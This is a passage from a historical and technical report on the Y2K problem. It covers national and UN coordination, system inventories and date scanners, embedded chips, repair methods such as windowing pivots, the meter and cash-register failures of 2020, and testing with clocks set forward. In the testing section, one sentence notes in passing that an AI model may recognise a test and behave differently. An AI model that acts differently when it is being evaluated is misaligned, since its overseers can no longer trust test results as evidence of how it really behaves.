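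The UK Government judged Action 2000 crucial to the programme's success, but it was assessing a body it had created. The review also records that Action 2000 and the departments sometimes clashed, and that some officials found the number of committees confusing. In the last months before the rollover, companies resisted Action 2000's requests to publish more, so it sponsored pages in 600 regional and local newspapers. Taskforce 2000 had less money and a narrower task, so the results can't be used to judge whether an industry-led campaign would have done as well with the same resources.

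### An international centre with no authority

The United Nations passed a resolution in June 1998 calling on all countries to prepare their critical systems. By that summer, Koskinen saw that the UN would not take on the coordination by itself. With the help of Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the UN, he arranged for member countries to be invited to a meeting in New York in December. He had hoped for about 30 countries. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) and GAO both counted over 120, while Koskinen remembers 100 and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported close to 100.

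Most of those attending were national coordinators, the officials in charge of Y2K in their own countries. They wanted a permanent point of contact, and the Center opened in February 1999 under a UN working group, with money from the World Bank. It was never formally part of either organisation, which it considered an advantage because it could approach governments in the name of the UN and the World Bank without waiting for their official procedures.

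The International Y2K Cooperation Center sent a bulletin every ten days or so to more than 400 people in over 170 countries, but it could not order any country to act. It helped organise 45 conferences in eight regions, where coordinators compared methods. A second UN meeting in June 1999 drew over 170 countries. The center also built a network for reporting failures on the night of the rollover. Aid agencies and the World Bank paid for some repairs in poorer countries, with over $100 million in direct assistance and $169 million in loans.

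Shared information let late starters save on testing as well as on repair tools. In the early years nobody knew where in a power station or telephone exchange the faulty embedded systems might be, but countries that started later could go straight to the few kinds of equipment that had caused serious trouble elsewhere. Many organisations, however, kept their databases of test results closed because of liability, security or commercial advantage. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that closed data were useful to those who had them when they covered particular products, such as medical devices, but were usually no better than public information when they covered whole organisations, such as airports.

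The Center also defended self-reporting. It concluded that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome in their own countries better than outsiders had, because they would have to answer for the result and so were cautious. For example, outsiders worried about Russian gas supplies, but the Finnish gas company, which relied entirely on Russian gas, correctly dismissed the concern.

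This is weaker evidence than it looks. The coordinators were the Center's own network and could review the report in draft. Since very little went wrong anywhere, every optimistic forecast proved right, including any that had no basis. Still, the argument about accountability is sound for forecasts made late in 1999, for the same reason that the last American figures are more believable than the early ones. From the start of 2000, the Center planned to close quickly, and it set the date for 1 March.

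### Which of GAO's lessons needed a date

In September 2000 GAO described which lessons from Y2K the government should apply to its other computer problems, above all security. It attributed the federal effort's success to oversight by Congress, central leadership, partnerships with states and industry, open communication, and special arrangements for staff and money. It recommended that agencies continue seven practices: attention from top managers, risk analysis, project management, complete inventories with control over changes, independent reviews, better testing, and planning for failures.

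OMB objected that Y2K had been a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and therefore much simpler than security, where the threat keeps changing. It added that what worked for Y2K might not be the best approach to anything else. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique and finite but maintained that many of the methods would still be useful.

A list of an organisation's systems, a record of changes to them and a second opinion on whether they work are useful even without a deadline. After the rollover, the Environmental Protection Agency had a complete picture of its equipment and software for the first time. One region of the British customs service used its new inventory to cut its local administrative systems by almost 60 per cent. Yet Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory before Y2K. Inventories would have been just as useful in 1990, but it took a deadline to get agencies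 to complete them.

The progress reports depended more directly on the date. The figure of 40 per cent in May 1998 was alarming only because everyone knew how many months were left. The percentage also depended on a fixed definition of the flaw. An agency could count a system as finished once it had checked it for two-digit years, whereas a system checked for security holes might need checking again the next week if someone discovered a new kind of attack.

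Because Y2K work had an end date, Congress could also approve a single large sum of emergency money, and agencies could ask retired programmers to come back for a year or two. GAO wanted lasting funding and skilled staff for security, but agencies would have to compete for the money in every annual budget and with private employers' salaries for the staff.

The common deadline gave competitors a reason to cooperate. The Center also cited the "unmovable deadline", along with countries' dependence on one another, as a reason for international cooperation. Some cooperation continued after the date passed. By June 2000 the banking and telecommunications industries had each set up a centre for sharing information about security threats, and the government expected several more by the end of the year.

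Leadership did not last as well. The Council stayed open to watch for trouble on 29 February and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). By September, GAO complained that nobody had taken over the Council's role across the government. Audits had just found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies, including poor control over access to sensitive systems and over changes to software. These weaknesses remained after a year in which the government had reported almost all its mission-critical systems ready for 2000. The comparison supports OMB's view that success with Y2K would not carry over by itself. However, security differed from Y2K in having both a changing threat and no fixed deadline, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

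GAO proposed a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, who would give computer systems the full-time attention Koskinen had given Y2K. OMB opposed this, arguing that its own deputy director already had the necessary powers and that the Council had dealt with only one issue for a limited time. Congress compromised in the E-Government Act of 2002, which created an office for electronic government inside OMB under an administrator appointed by the president. GAO judged that this substantially met its proposal.

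## Finding the dates and deciding what to repair first

An agency could not report how many of its systems were ready until it knew which systems it had. GAO's plan placed this inventory in the assessment phase, the second of five. By the end of August 1997, ten months before GAO wanted repairs finished, only half of the 24 major departments and agencies said they had completed that phase. The other twelve accounted for about 70 per cent of the government's estimated Y2K costs.

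### Listing the systems

GAO advised agencies to first identify their core activities and judge how much harm a failure would do to each, then list the systems behind them. The entry for each system gave its owner, the activity it supported, its hardware, programming language, database and operating system, and every connection through which it exchanged data. It also recorded whether the agency still had adequate documentation and the source code, which is the text that programmers write and another program translates into a form the computer can run.

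Either side could break a connection by changing its date format, so agencies had to contact everyone they exchanged data with. GAO also wanted the assessment to cover telephone switches and building equipment, which computer departments did not normally manage.

Purchased software was hard to list. In *The Year 2000 Problem*, a 1997 study from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Smith, Müller and Tilley warned that a vendor might guarantee only the newest version of a product. Some customers had skipped releases, and moving to the newest could also mean changing the software around it. Some vendors had gone out of business. Smith and his colleagues expected even a high-level inventory to take three to six months.

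They also heard in interviews that some organisations could not get at up to 20 per cent of their source code. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single group in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. None of them was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing errors. Programmers had typically made corrections in copies they kept in their own directories, written nothing down and then left the company. A company could therefore repair a source file that had the right name but was the wrong version, and bring back errors that someone had fixed years earlier.

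### What the scanners found and missed

Where the source code existed, a scanner could search it for dates. The simplest scanners looked for names that matched a list of patterns, such as anything ending in "-DATE" or "-YY". According to *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, an article for programmers, drawing up this list was the most important step because the whole search depended on it.

*An Inventory of UTC Dependencies for IRAF* (Seaman, 2011) describes a search for date-related code in IRAF, a software package that astronomers use to process images. Seaman led the package's Y2K work. His team searched for strings such as "century", "year" and "19" and listed about 124 files, less than 1 per cent of the code. About two-thirds of these needed no change, leaving roughly 40 that did. But when several hits fell in one part of the package, the team often reviewed all the code in that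 part. The whole project took perhaps one and a half to two years of staff time.

IRAF's programmers had followed common rules. Smith and colleagues found that in business systems, a single application might contain 40 to 50 date formats, and as much as 10 per cent of the code often needed changing.

A search by name misses any date whose name contains none of the search patterns, and it also raises false alarms. The patent *Process and tool for scalable automated data field replacement* gives the example of a field named PREMIUM-YEAR-TO-DATE, which a search for "YEAR" wrongly marks as a date. A longer list of patterns catches more dates but raises more false alarms. Missed dates are more serious, because a programmer can dismiss a false alarm by reading a few lines, while a missed date stays in the program until a test or the rollover exposes it. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's published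 a simple scanner whose author accepted false alarms for the sake of caution.

Better tools also checked the format of a field, such as six digits divided into three pairs, and looked for telltale numbers such as 365. They could then follow the data from field to field. Suppose a program copies INVOICE-DATE into a field named HOLD-1, and later compares HOLD-1 with HOLD-2. A name search finds only INVOICE-DATE. A tool that follows the copy marks HOLD-1 as a date, and then HOLD-2, because programs normally compare dates only with other dates. It repeats this until it finds no new fields. IBM (1998) likewise told its customers to trace references back to their source and investigate how other software used the data.

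Such tools could still miss a date inside a key, the value a program uses to look up a record. An insurer might number a policy 9900417, with the year of issue in the first two digits, and store it in a field named POLICY-NO that looks like an ordinary number. In a file sorted by policy number, the first policy of 2000 goes to the front because its number starts with 00. A tool that follows data will find the year if the program builds the number from a date, but not if a clerk types the number in. The software company Micro Focus sold a scanner that reported only statements where a date might cause a logical error. The operations it treated as suspect included comparisons, sorting, subtraction, and reading and writing indexed files, which programs search by key.

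Some dates were outside the programs, in the scripts that control which jobs a mainframe runs. Smith and colleagues concluded that no single method could find the dates automatically without either missing many of them or flagging many items that weren't dates.

Even an imperfect scan was better than a manager's guess. One interviewee had offered organisations a free trial analysis of a million lines of code. Each time, the number of faulty lines was several orders of magnitude higher than the chief information officer had estimated. The interviewee may have been hoping to sell repairs, but an organisation could check the count by reading the lines.

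### Embedded systems

Owners of embedded systems usually had no code to scan. The program was in a chip inside the equipment, and the equipment's manufacturer often had not written it. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, explained that specialist firms designed many of these parts and sold them to the manufacturers, so electricity companies often lacked the expertise to judge them. Redmond Channel Partner's *Get Your Embedded Systems Ready for Y2K* (1999) warned that the job of checking embedded systems could fall to whoever looked after the office PCs. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, according to Thomas.

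Testing every system was impractical. LA Weekly pointed out that nobody could fully test a power station by moving one central clock forward, because many controllers had their own clocks. The more critical the equipment, the harder it was to stop for a test. A test could also reveal a fault without showing its cause. Process Engineering's *Leap Year of Faith* reported that the source of the problem could not be located in 53 per cent of non-compliant systems.

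Because little was known about individual devices, estimates of the total varied widely. The British figures of 7 billion embedded systems and a 5 per cent failure rate, from an Action 2000 brochure of February 1998, imply 350 million faulty devices. RT Magazine's *Preparing for the Millennium*, written for respiratory therapists, gave over 70 billion systems, of which 7 to 8 per cent might fail, which would be about 5 billion, or 14 times the British figure. LA Weekly put the number of controllers at 25 to 40 billion.

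The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers. About 10 per cent of them, or 83, used dates in some way, and 4 per cent of those 83, or about three controllers, had a problem with dates in 2000. That is 0.4 per cent of all the controllers tested. The faults were in a subtraction routine and in the handling of the leap day. Thomas reproduces these figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center's advisory on controllers.

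General forecasts of chip failures also fell. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent. The table applies each rate to Kraft's 832 controllers.

| Source of the rate | Failure rate | Faulty controllers out of 832 |
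|---|---|---|
| Action 2000, more sophisticated devices | 50–80% | 416–666 |
| Action 2000, manufacturing | 15% | 125 |
| RT Magazine, all devices | 7–8% | 58–67 |
| Action 2000, all devices | 5% | 42 |
| Forecasts of late 1998 and early 1999 | 2–3% | 17–25 |
| Kraft's own tests | 0.4% | 3 |
| Forecast of late 1999 | 0.001% | fewer than 1 |

Kraft found about one-fortieth of the faults that the manufacturing estimate implies. Kraft is only one company, and its rate is still more than 300 times the one forecast in late 1999. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people counted. A rate for all chips includes huge numbers that don't use the date. Turley (1997) reported that many designers of embedded systems were largely ignoring the problem for this reason. A Gartner analyst told Control Engineering's *Year 2000* that even most PLCs had lacked a real-time clock until recently. He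 expected most of the trouble in smart instruments that used the date to schedule their next recalibration. Anyone who tested mainly such instruments would get a high rate, and would badly overestimate the problem by applying it to all chips.

The early estimates also ran high because people counted any wrong date as a failure. The International Y2K Cooperation Center complained that too few people asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. It found that failures in equipment with embedded processors often gave managers incorrect information but did not stop the service. Los Angeles Business Journal's *The Hidden Threat of Embedded Systems* reported that the airline KLM had found over 120 non-compliant chips on board, and asked readers to imagine an aircraft losing its engines and navigation at midnight. Nobody can tell whether that fear is justified from the number of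 chips alone, without knowing what each chip does with the date.

Auckland's traffic lights show why it mattered to know which parts of a system depended on the date. The New Zealand Herald cited a Gartner estimate that more than 35 per cent of large control systems like the city's would have problems. But the controllers at the junctions did not depend on the date, and the council planned to use the central system only to log faults on the night of the rollover.

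Some of the people quoted also had something to sell. A vice-president of TAVA Technologies, a consulting firm, told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that software was "just the tip of the iceberg" and that the chips were the real problem. But Action 2000 provided its services for free, so commercial interest cannot explain all the high figures.

The fall to 0.001 per cent may partly reflect the fact that many owners had replaced the devices they knew to be faulty by late 1999. The lower figure also came too late to save anyone much work. Andy Nurse, who managed embedded systems for Action 2000, told Process Engineering that the problem was "a minefield with maybe just one mine in it". Kraft had to treat all 832 controllers as mission-critical, because if one failed or gave wrong results, the company would have to stop the process and perhaps destroy food that might not have cooked properly.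 Kraft could not have used a low average failure rate to identify the three controllers that needed fixing.

### Deciding what to leave

Software projects that fall behind normally finish late, but the Y2K deadline could not be moved, so an organisation that fell behind had to leave some work undone. If it had 30 systems to repair, could finish one a month and had 24 months left, six would be unrepaired at the rollover, though the organisation could choose which ones.

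Several advisers called this triage, after the way doctors sort casualties when they cannot treat everyone. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in February 1999 that many organisations had started so late that they had to concentrate on what they needed to survive and give up on long-term solutions.

GAO's 1997 guide sorted systems into those that an agency must convert or replace, those that it should, and those that could wait. Agencies also had to identify in advance what they would lack the time or money to convert. Smith and colleagues recommended repairing mission-critical systems at any cost unless a replacement was due soon, and allowing unimportant ones to fail if resources ran out. For those in between, managers had to weigh the system's value against the cost, difficulty and time remaining, and reconsider as the work progressed. Every system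 they left unrepaired needed a contingency plan.

A system's importance depended on where it was. Heathrow told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed, whereas people in a small office could use the stairs. De Jager suggested to Dataquest's *Embedded '00's* that owners list all their electronically controlled equipment and ask of each item, "if that fails, do I care?" If the answer was yes, they had to work out how best to restore it.

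GAO also ranked systems by when they would first fail. A program that issued three-year licences would have to process expiry dates in 2000 as early as 1997, so it might need repair before a more important program that used only the current date.

Owners used the inventory and the ranking to decide what to do with each system. They could repair an important program if its source code was available, and otherwise had to rebuild or replace it. They could retire a program nobody needed, which also saved the cost of testing it. If a device's only fault was printing the wrong year, they could leave it alone.

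Some repairs to less important systems were still outstanding when the Senate committee published its final report in February 2000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center thought that dealing with critical infrastructure first had worked splendidly. The lack of serious disruption suggests that organisations were right about what could wait, but it cannot show how many of the systems they repaired first would have failed without repair.

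### What the inventories were worth afterwards

According to the Center, most organisations, like the federal agencies, had lacked a complete inventory, and many discovered duplicate systems that they could merge or shut down instead of repairing. The Senate committee found that many organisations that kept their old systems had at least documented them for the first time. Kliem (1999), in *Is history destined to repeat itself?*, thought that without Y2K many firms would not have known how much software they owned or what kinds.

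These benefits came mainly from the general part of the assessment. If someone discovered a flaw in a commercial database in 2001, a company with an up-to-date inventory could look up which of its systems used that database, who was responsible for them and which activities the flaw would disrupt. The list of date fields, which had taken so much of the programmers' time, would not help.

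## Ways of repairing a date, and what each left behind

*A Comparison of Year 2000 Solutions* (Fisher, 1998) treats three techniques as basic, apart from retiring or replacing a system. Expansion stored the century with the date, encoding fit the century into the space the date already occupied, and windowing left the data alone and had the program infer the century. The techniques differed in how much had to change at the same time and in how long the repair would last.

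### Storing all four digits

Date expansion means storing the year with four digits. In its planning guide, IBM called this the only complete, long-term solution. But it was a lot of work, because programs read each item from a fixed place in a record.

Suppose a pension file holds the date of birth in characters 21 to 26 of each record, as 350412 for 12 April 1935, and a postcode from character 27. Expanding the date to 19350412 moves the start of the postcode to character 29. A program that still expects the old layout reads the date as 193504, the fourth day of month 35, and takes the leftover "12" for the start of the postcode. Programmers therefore had to change the file and every program that used it, as *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem* pointed out. Even programs that only printed address labels had to be changed. Inside each program, according to *Date Compression and Year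 2000 Challenges*, programmers also had to check any variable that used a changed variable, and any variable that used that one.

Longer dates needed more disk space, and during the conversion an organisation needed room for both versions of a file. But the calculations often stayed the same. IBM told its customers that if only the length of the date fields changed, they could simply recompile the routine.

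Expanding stored years to four digits did not stop people from typing two. If clerks kept entering "00", the program still had to supply a century, and IBM suggested asking the clerk whenever the date was historical. Owners could also leave two-digit years on reports that only people read, but such a report might later become another program's input.

### Bridges between old and new

Few organisations could convert a large file and all its programs at once. A bridge program let them do it gradually by reading records in one date format and writing them in the other. It could run every time a repaired program exchanged data with an unrepaired one, or work through a file once, record by record. *Y2K Solution Approaches*, from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, also lists keeping two versions of a database, one for compliant software and one for the rest.

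A bridge can easily turn 2000 into 00 for an old program. To turn 00 into a four-digit year, it needs a rule for guessing the century, which the old record does not contain. A company that had expanded all its own dates still relied on such a guess if a supplier sent it two-digit years.

### Fitting the century into the old space

Compression fitted the full year into the existing space, so neighbouring fields did not have to move. An ordinary character takes one byte, but a format called packed decimal fits two digits into a byte, so the two bytes that used to hold "99" can hold 1999. Another method kept the date at six characters but replaced the month and day with the day of the year, which freed one character for the century, 0 for the 1900s and 1 for the 2000s. The last day of 1999 became 099365 and the next day became 100001, so the dates sorted in the right order.

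Programmers could update programs one at a time to recognise both the old and the packed format, and convert the data later. However, packed dates were hard to read without conversion, and other types of computer might not handle the format. IBM recommended compression only where expansion cost too much and the field could not grow, and it reminded customers that saving storage had caused the problem.

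IBM liked encoding least. One version kept two characters but counted the years since 1900 in base 36, using the digits 0 to 9 and then the letters A to Z. The year 1972 is 72 years after 1900, or 2 × 36 + 0, so it was written "20". The year 2000 is 2 × 36 + 28, so it was written "2S". An unconverted program would read "20" as 1920, so all the programs sharing the data had to change together.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem also mentions shifting dates back 28 years. Weekdays and leap years repeat every 28 years between 1901 and 2099, so a program can process 2000 as 1972 and still get the right weekdays. Its owner subtracts 28 from every year entered and adds 28 to every year in the output. The program can then no longer handle dates before 1928, and the original problem returns in 2028.

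| Repair | 1999 becomes | 2000 becomes | Last usable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | 1999 | 2000 | 9999 |
| Century digit | 099 | 100 | 2899 |
| Two digits in base 16 | 63 | 64 | 2155 |
| Two digits in base 36 | 2R | 2S | 3195 |
| 28-year shift | 71 | 72 | 2027 |

### Windowing

Windowing left the files and databases as they were. Programmers inserted code wherever a program used a date, and this code worked out the century from a cut-off year, the pivot:

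1. Take the two-digit year.
2. If it is less than the pivot, add 2000.
3. Otherwise, add 1900.

With a pivot of 20, the program places two-digit years below 20 in the 2000s and the rest in the 1900s, so it reads "19" as 2019 and "20" as 1920. This rule covers the 100 years from 1920 to 2019 and misreads any other year as one within that range. For example, someone born in 1915 has the birth year "15" on file, which the program reads as 2015.

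A higher pivot made the repair last longer, but the program then misread more of the older dates. Florida State University's *The Y2K Solutions* gives 65 as the pivot for SCCS, a tool for tracking versions of a program. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem used 50 as its example, and IBM used 61.

| Pivot | Oldest year the program reads correctly | Age reached in 2000 by someone born that year | First year the program misreads |
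|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1920 | 80 | 2020 |
| 35 | 1935 | 65 | 2035 |
| 50 | 1950 | 50 | 2050 |
| 61 | 1961 | 39 | 2061 |
| 65 | 1965 | 35 | 2065 |

A pension office could hardly use a pivot of 50, since it would move the birth years of nearly all its pensioners into the future. Even a pivot of 20 misread the birth years of people over 80. A pivot of 65 would do no harm in a program that handled only recent invoices. Programs still in use with a pivot of 35 or 50 will begin to misread the current year in 2035 or 2050, respectively. Many computer clocks will reach a separate date limit in 2038.

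Windowing also did not correct the order of records, so programmers had to add code for sorting. The extra step at every date slowed the program.

A sliding window moves the pivot forward automatically each year. In IBM's example, the window extends 35 years back and 64 years ahead, so in 1995 it covers 1960 to 2059, and in 1996 it covers 1961 to 2060. The current year always stays inside the window, but old records eventually fall outside it. In 1995 the program reads a record dated "60" as 1960, but from 1 January 1996 it reads the same record as 2060. A sliding window therefore suits data that an organisation deletes after a few years, such as payment card expiry dates, but is dangerous for archives.

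### When two systems use different pivots

Enterprise Systems Journal's *Post-2000 Errors* (1999) warned of applications in the same company with pivots of 50 and 35. Suppose the first handles loans and the second handles personnel records. The loan system stores the year of a mortgage's final payment, 2042, as "42" and reads it correctly because 42 is less than 50. It then sends the date to the personnel system, which reads it as 1942 because 42 is greater than 35. In the other direction, the loan system reads the birth year of an employee born in 1942 as 2042.

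The two systems disagree only about the years 35 to 49, so a test that sends only dates around the rollover, such as 99 and 00, will miss the conflict. Both systems' rules are unambiguous, so each system can be compliant by itself. The British definition of compliance let a system infer the century by any unambiguous rule and did not require different systems to use the same one.

IBM insisted that every program receiving windowed dates use the same assumptions as the program that sent them, including the same current date for sliding windows. Or the sender could first convert the year to four digits, if the receiver could accept them.

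The best protection inside an organisation was to put all the date rules into one shared routine that every program called. IBM recommended this above all other repairs because the routine could handle both two-digit and four-digit years, and programmers would only have to maintain the rules in one place. IBM also sold a product, Language Environment, that contained such a routine, but its advice matches Neumann's view of how programmers should have handled dates from the start.

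### Replacing the system, or leaving it alone

An organisation that replaced a program could buy compliant software or write its own. Sometimes the supplier forced the change. IBM announced that an older type of catalogue for finding files on its mainframes would stop working after 1999, so customers had to move to a newer one.

Organisations that replaced a program still had to deal with old dates, because they had to bring over their existing data. Late delivery, a usual risk with new software, was also more serious here, because a half-written replacement would be useless on 1 January, whereas a repaired program could go back into service with some minor faults.

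Sometimes it was cheaper to do the work by hand for a few days than to repair the program. IBM gave the example of a daily sales report that compares each day with the previous seven. The report would mix dates from 1999 and 2000 for only about a week, then be right again without repair.

### New errors in repaired code

Repairs could introduce new errors. A Y2K fix at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, led it to threaten 1,000 taxpayers by mistake, according to a list of computer risks at SRI International.

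Estimates of how often this happened came mostly from people who sold tools or advice. Capers Jones, chairman of the firm Software Productivity Research, calculated at least one defect for every 144 lines of repaired COBOL. Steve Angelo, a vice-president of Reasoning, Inc., which sold inspections of repaired code, said that even the best programmer typically made three errors in every 100 changes. Enterprise Systems Journal's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999) gives both figures but no method for either.

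According to the same article, the average program under repair in late 1998 had almost 800 defects, most of them bad fixes unrelated to the century. At one defect per 144 lines, such a program would have about 115,000 lines. Jones was therefore probably counting all the lines in large applications, including lines that nobody had changed.

Enterprise Systems Journal reported that the consultancy Galorath used an estimating program, SEER-SEM, to predict how many new defects one large client would have after repair and testing. The client had 682 systems and over 44 million lines of code, and Galorath predicted more than 8,000 defects. That is about 12 per system, or one for every 5,500 lines. At Jones's rate, the same code would contain around 300,000. Testing might explain some of the difference, since Jones's figure seems to describe programs still under repair. But Galorath's figure was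 a model's estimate, and nobody had counted the actual errors.

Galorath also forecast over four million new defects at the 500 largest American corporations. Four million is 500 times 8,000, so the total may be just one client's forecast multiplied by 500.

AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* described the fixes as numerous but straightforward, with a difficulty of perhaps 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. They could still have introduced many errors, because a programmer who makes thousands of easy changes will get some of them wrong. The evidence supports the claim that repairs caused new errors, but none of these rates is good enough to calculate how many.

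Different types of repair were likely to cause errors in different places. Expansion moved fields, so a program could read the wrong part of a record. Windowing added new logic, which could introduce new mistakes, as Lee Mulder of the Y2K firm Into 2000 told Enterprise Systems Journal. For programs that did not recognise 2000 as a leap year, IBM warned against adding a special case for that one year, because the formula would still be wrong for 2400.

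Companies that could afford it had someone check the repaired code separately. The jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney finished its repairs early and used the spare time to look for errors with CodeEyes, a tool that simulated running COBOL programs line by line. CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999) gives the licence fee as 5 to 12 cents per line. A company with 44 million lines would have paid between $2.2 million and $5.3 million.

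### January 2020

On 1 January 2020, parking meters in New York stopped accepting payment cards. The city had about 14,000 meters, and crews had repaired just over 1,750 by 3 January, according to NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020). Dozens of other American cities, including Washington and Las Vegas, had the same problem. The manufacturer, Flowbird, supplied a fix immediately, but crews had to install it meter by meter, and the city expected this to take until the following Thursday. Drivers could still pay with coins or a phone app.

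In Poland, cash registers made by Novitus failed to move their date to 2020. Novitus could not repair them remotely, so shops had to send them to service centres. *Gigantyczna awaria kas fiskalnych w całej Polsce* ("Huge failure of cash registers across Poland"), by Gut and Niemiec, cites a pharmacist in Kraków who said she knew of firms with 200 registers, none of which worked. She added that a pharmacy with only one register could not open at all.

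Some people quickly blamed old Y2K repairs. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* quotes Jef Poskanzer of ACME Laboratories, who wrote that a common fix had read 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s, so systems still using it now treated 2020 as 1920. Leprince-Ringuet (2020), in *The Y2K bug is back causing headaches for developers again*, also concluded that some developers had only postponed the problem to 2020. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* explains why this was tempting. A programmer who had not finished by the end of 1999 could move the cut-off by a year, giving up 1900 to gain 2000, and could repeat this a year later or move it by 20 years at once.

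A pivot of 20 would certainly cause failures on 1 January 2020, but neither manufacturer mentioned a pivot. Flowbird blamed an anti-fraud setting that had disabled card payments on its meters, and Novitus blamed a clock fault in its registers. New York's transport department said the meter software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020, which the supplier had never updated, according to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*. Someone may have set that date for reasons unrelated to Y2K. The meters and registers may therefore be examples of an expired Y2K repair, but nobody has shown that they are.

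If the city's account is right, the meters show how an organisation can miss a date written into its own software. IBM had warned in 1998 that customers using several fixed windows might lose track of when each program needed adjusting. A sliding window would have removed this risk for equipment that mainly deals with the current date.

### How the time left decided the repair

IBM advised customers to consider a shared date routine first, followed by expansion, compression, windowing and encoding. It regarded windowing as a temporary fix, suitable mainly for programs that would soon be retired or that processed only current dates. It admitted that this was debatable, since some programs never need to cover more than 100 years. Customers also had to weigh their available time, staff and money, and time became the most important as the rollover approached.

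Suppose 20 programs share a file, and by 31 December 1999 the programmers have repaired only 15. If they used windowing, those 15 work and the company must manage without the other five. If they chose expansion and wrote no bridge programs, they cannot convert the file yet because the five unrepaired programs would misread it, so none of the 20 can use the new dates. A company with three years left could plan for expansion, the better repair, and absorb some delays, but one with six months left needed a method that produced a usable program at each step.

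*Windowing as a Y2K solution* (Enterprise Systems Journal, May 1999) recommended windowing as an effective and timely "Band Aid" for businesses that were still behind. In *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (Enterprise Systems Journal, 1999), Jones said that even companies that had started in 1994 or 1995 were having last-minute problems as they put repaired code back into service. He expected at least 15 per cent of all applications to miss the deadline.

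Windowing was often a sensible choice in 1999, provided that someone later replaced the program or moved its pivot. But after the rollover, the owner of a program with a pivot of 20 was in much the same position as the manager of the payroll program in 1985.

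## Testing with the clock set forward, and planning for what tests missed

The owner of a repaired system could test before the rollover whether the repair worked. The flaw depended on the date, which a computer takes from a clock that its operator can usually change. If the operator sets the clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999 and waits five minutes, the program runs as it would in 2000, and any failure happens while someone is watching. The false date doesn't change how the program behaves, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently.

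Thomas writes that testers set the clocks forward on the systems of the Millennium Dome, the London exhibition hall due to open on New Year's Eve. At midnight, so many errors appeared that they ran off the bottom of the screen before anyone could read them. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear company set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, expecting them to run normally. The computers did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.

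### Setting up a test

Testers had to change the data as well as the clock. If a pension office sets its computer to 3 January 2000 but runs the program on claims from 1998, the test covers only part of the repair, because none of the claims has the year 00. The testers also need claims dated 2000, and they must work out the correct answers beforehand. Otherwise they may not notice if the program calculates the age of a woman born in 1935 as 35.

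Testing was safest on a separate computer with a copy of the data, because a false date could do damage on a live system. A program that deletes old records might delete some too early. Passwords and software licences might expire, and real transactions entered during the test would carry a future date. A company could copy a payroll system fairly easily, but few could afford to duplicate a factory or power station for testing.

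Some faults also depended on what the computer was doing at midnight. Under the DOS operating system, a PC kept time by counting regular signals called interrupts. A program doing time-critical work could switch these off, which stopped the count. Thomas explains that if this happened across midnight on 31 December, the PC had to fetch the date from its clock chip afterwards, and could end up with a date in April 1980. The same PC might pass a test run while it was otherwise idle.

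The rollover was only one of the dates worth testing.

| Date | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| 9 September 1999 | Some programs used 9999 to mean an unknown date or the end of a file |
| 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000 | The two-digit year falls from 99 to 00 |
| 3 January 2000 | Offices and markets open, and many programs run for the first time in the new year |
| 29 February 2000 | A program that treats 2000 as an ordinary year rejects the date |
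| 1 March 2000 | A program that skipped the leap day is now one day ahead |
| 31 December 2000 | A program that expects 365 days meets day 366 |

The fear about 9 September was probably exaggerated. A program that stored dates as six digits would write 090999, which matches 9999 only if the program drops the zeros. The electricity industry still took the date seriously. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* reported that the industry planned two joint drills in 1999, one on 8–9 September and one on 9 April, which raised a similar worry because it was the 99th day of the year 99.

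Testers also had to check days of the week. January 1 was a Saturday in 2000 but a Monday in 1900. A door or heating system that took the year to be 1900 could therefore treat the weekend as working days, even if the date it displayed, 01/01/00, looked correct.

### From one program to a whole industry

The smallest test covered a single program. Programmers could first run the old and repaired versions on the same data from 1998 and compare the results. Any difference pointed to an error the repair had introduced, unless the old version had been wrong. They could then move the dates into 2000 to see whether the repair worked. Skipping the first comparison was risky because a repaired program might handle 2000 correctly but get current bills wrong.

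Two programs that passed separately could still fail together, for example if they used different pivot years to assign two-digit dates to a century. To find such faults, testers had to set all the connected computers to the same date and follow a transaction through all of them. At the US Defense Department, each military service tested its connected systems, while the department planned end-to-end tests of important processes and ran exercises that simulated military operations in 2000. GAO approved of this approach in March 1999 but warned that the department was still well behind schedule with 305 days left.

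Whole industries had the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a stockbroker's computers are of little use if the exchange cannot read its orders. The legal research site LLRX presented the American securities industry as a model for others. The Securities Industry Association, the trade body for brokers and investment banks, had spent more than 18 months planning a joint test. In July 1998 it held a trial with 12 exchanges and 29 firms that had already spent months testing their own systems. The Los Angeles Times article *Wall Street Firms Invest in Testing Computers for 'Millennium Bug'* describes how the participants set their test computers to 29 December 1999 and made mock trades in shares, bonds and options.

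They started on 29 December because a trade made that Wednesday was due to settle on Monday 3 January 2000, the first business day of the new year. Buyers and sellers of American shares then settled a trade, exchanging the money and the shares, three business days after agreeing it. A faulty program would compare the trade year, 99, with the settlement year, 00, and place the settlement before the trade.

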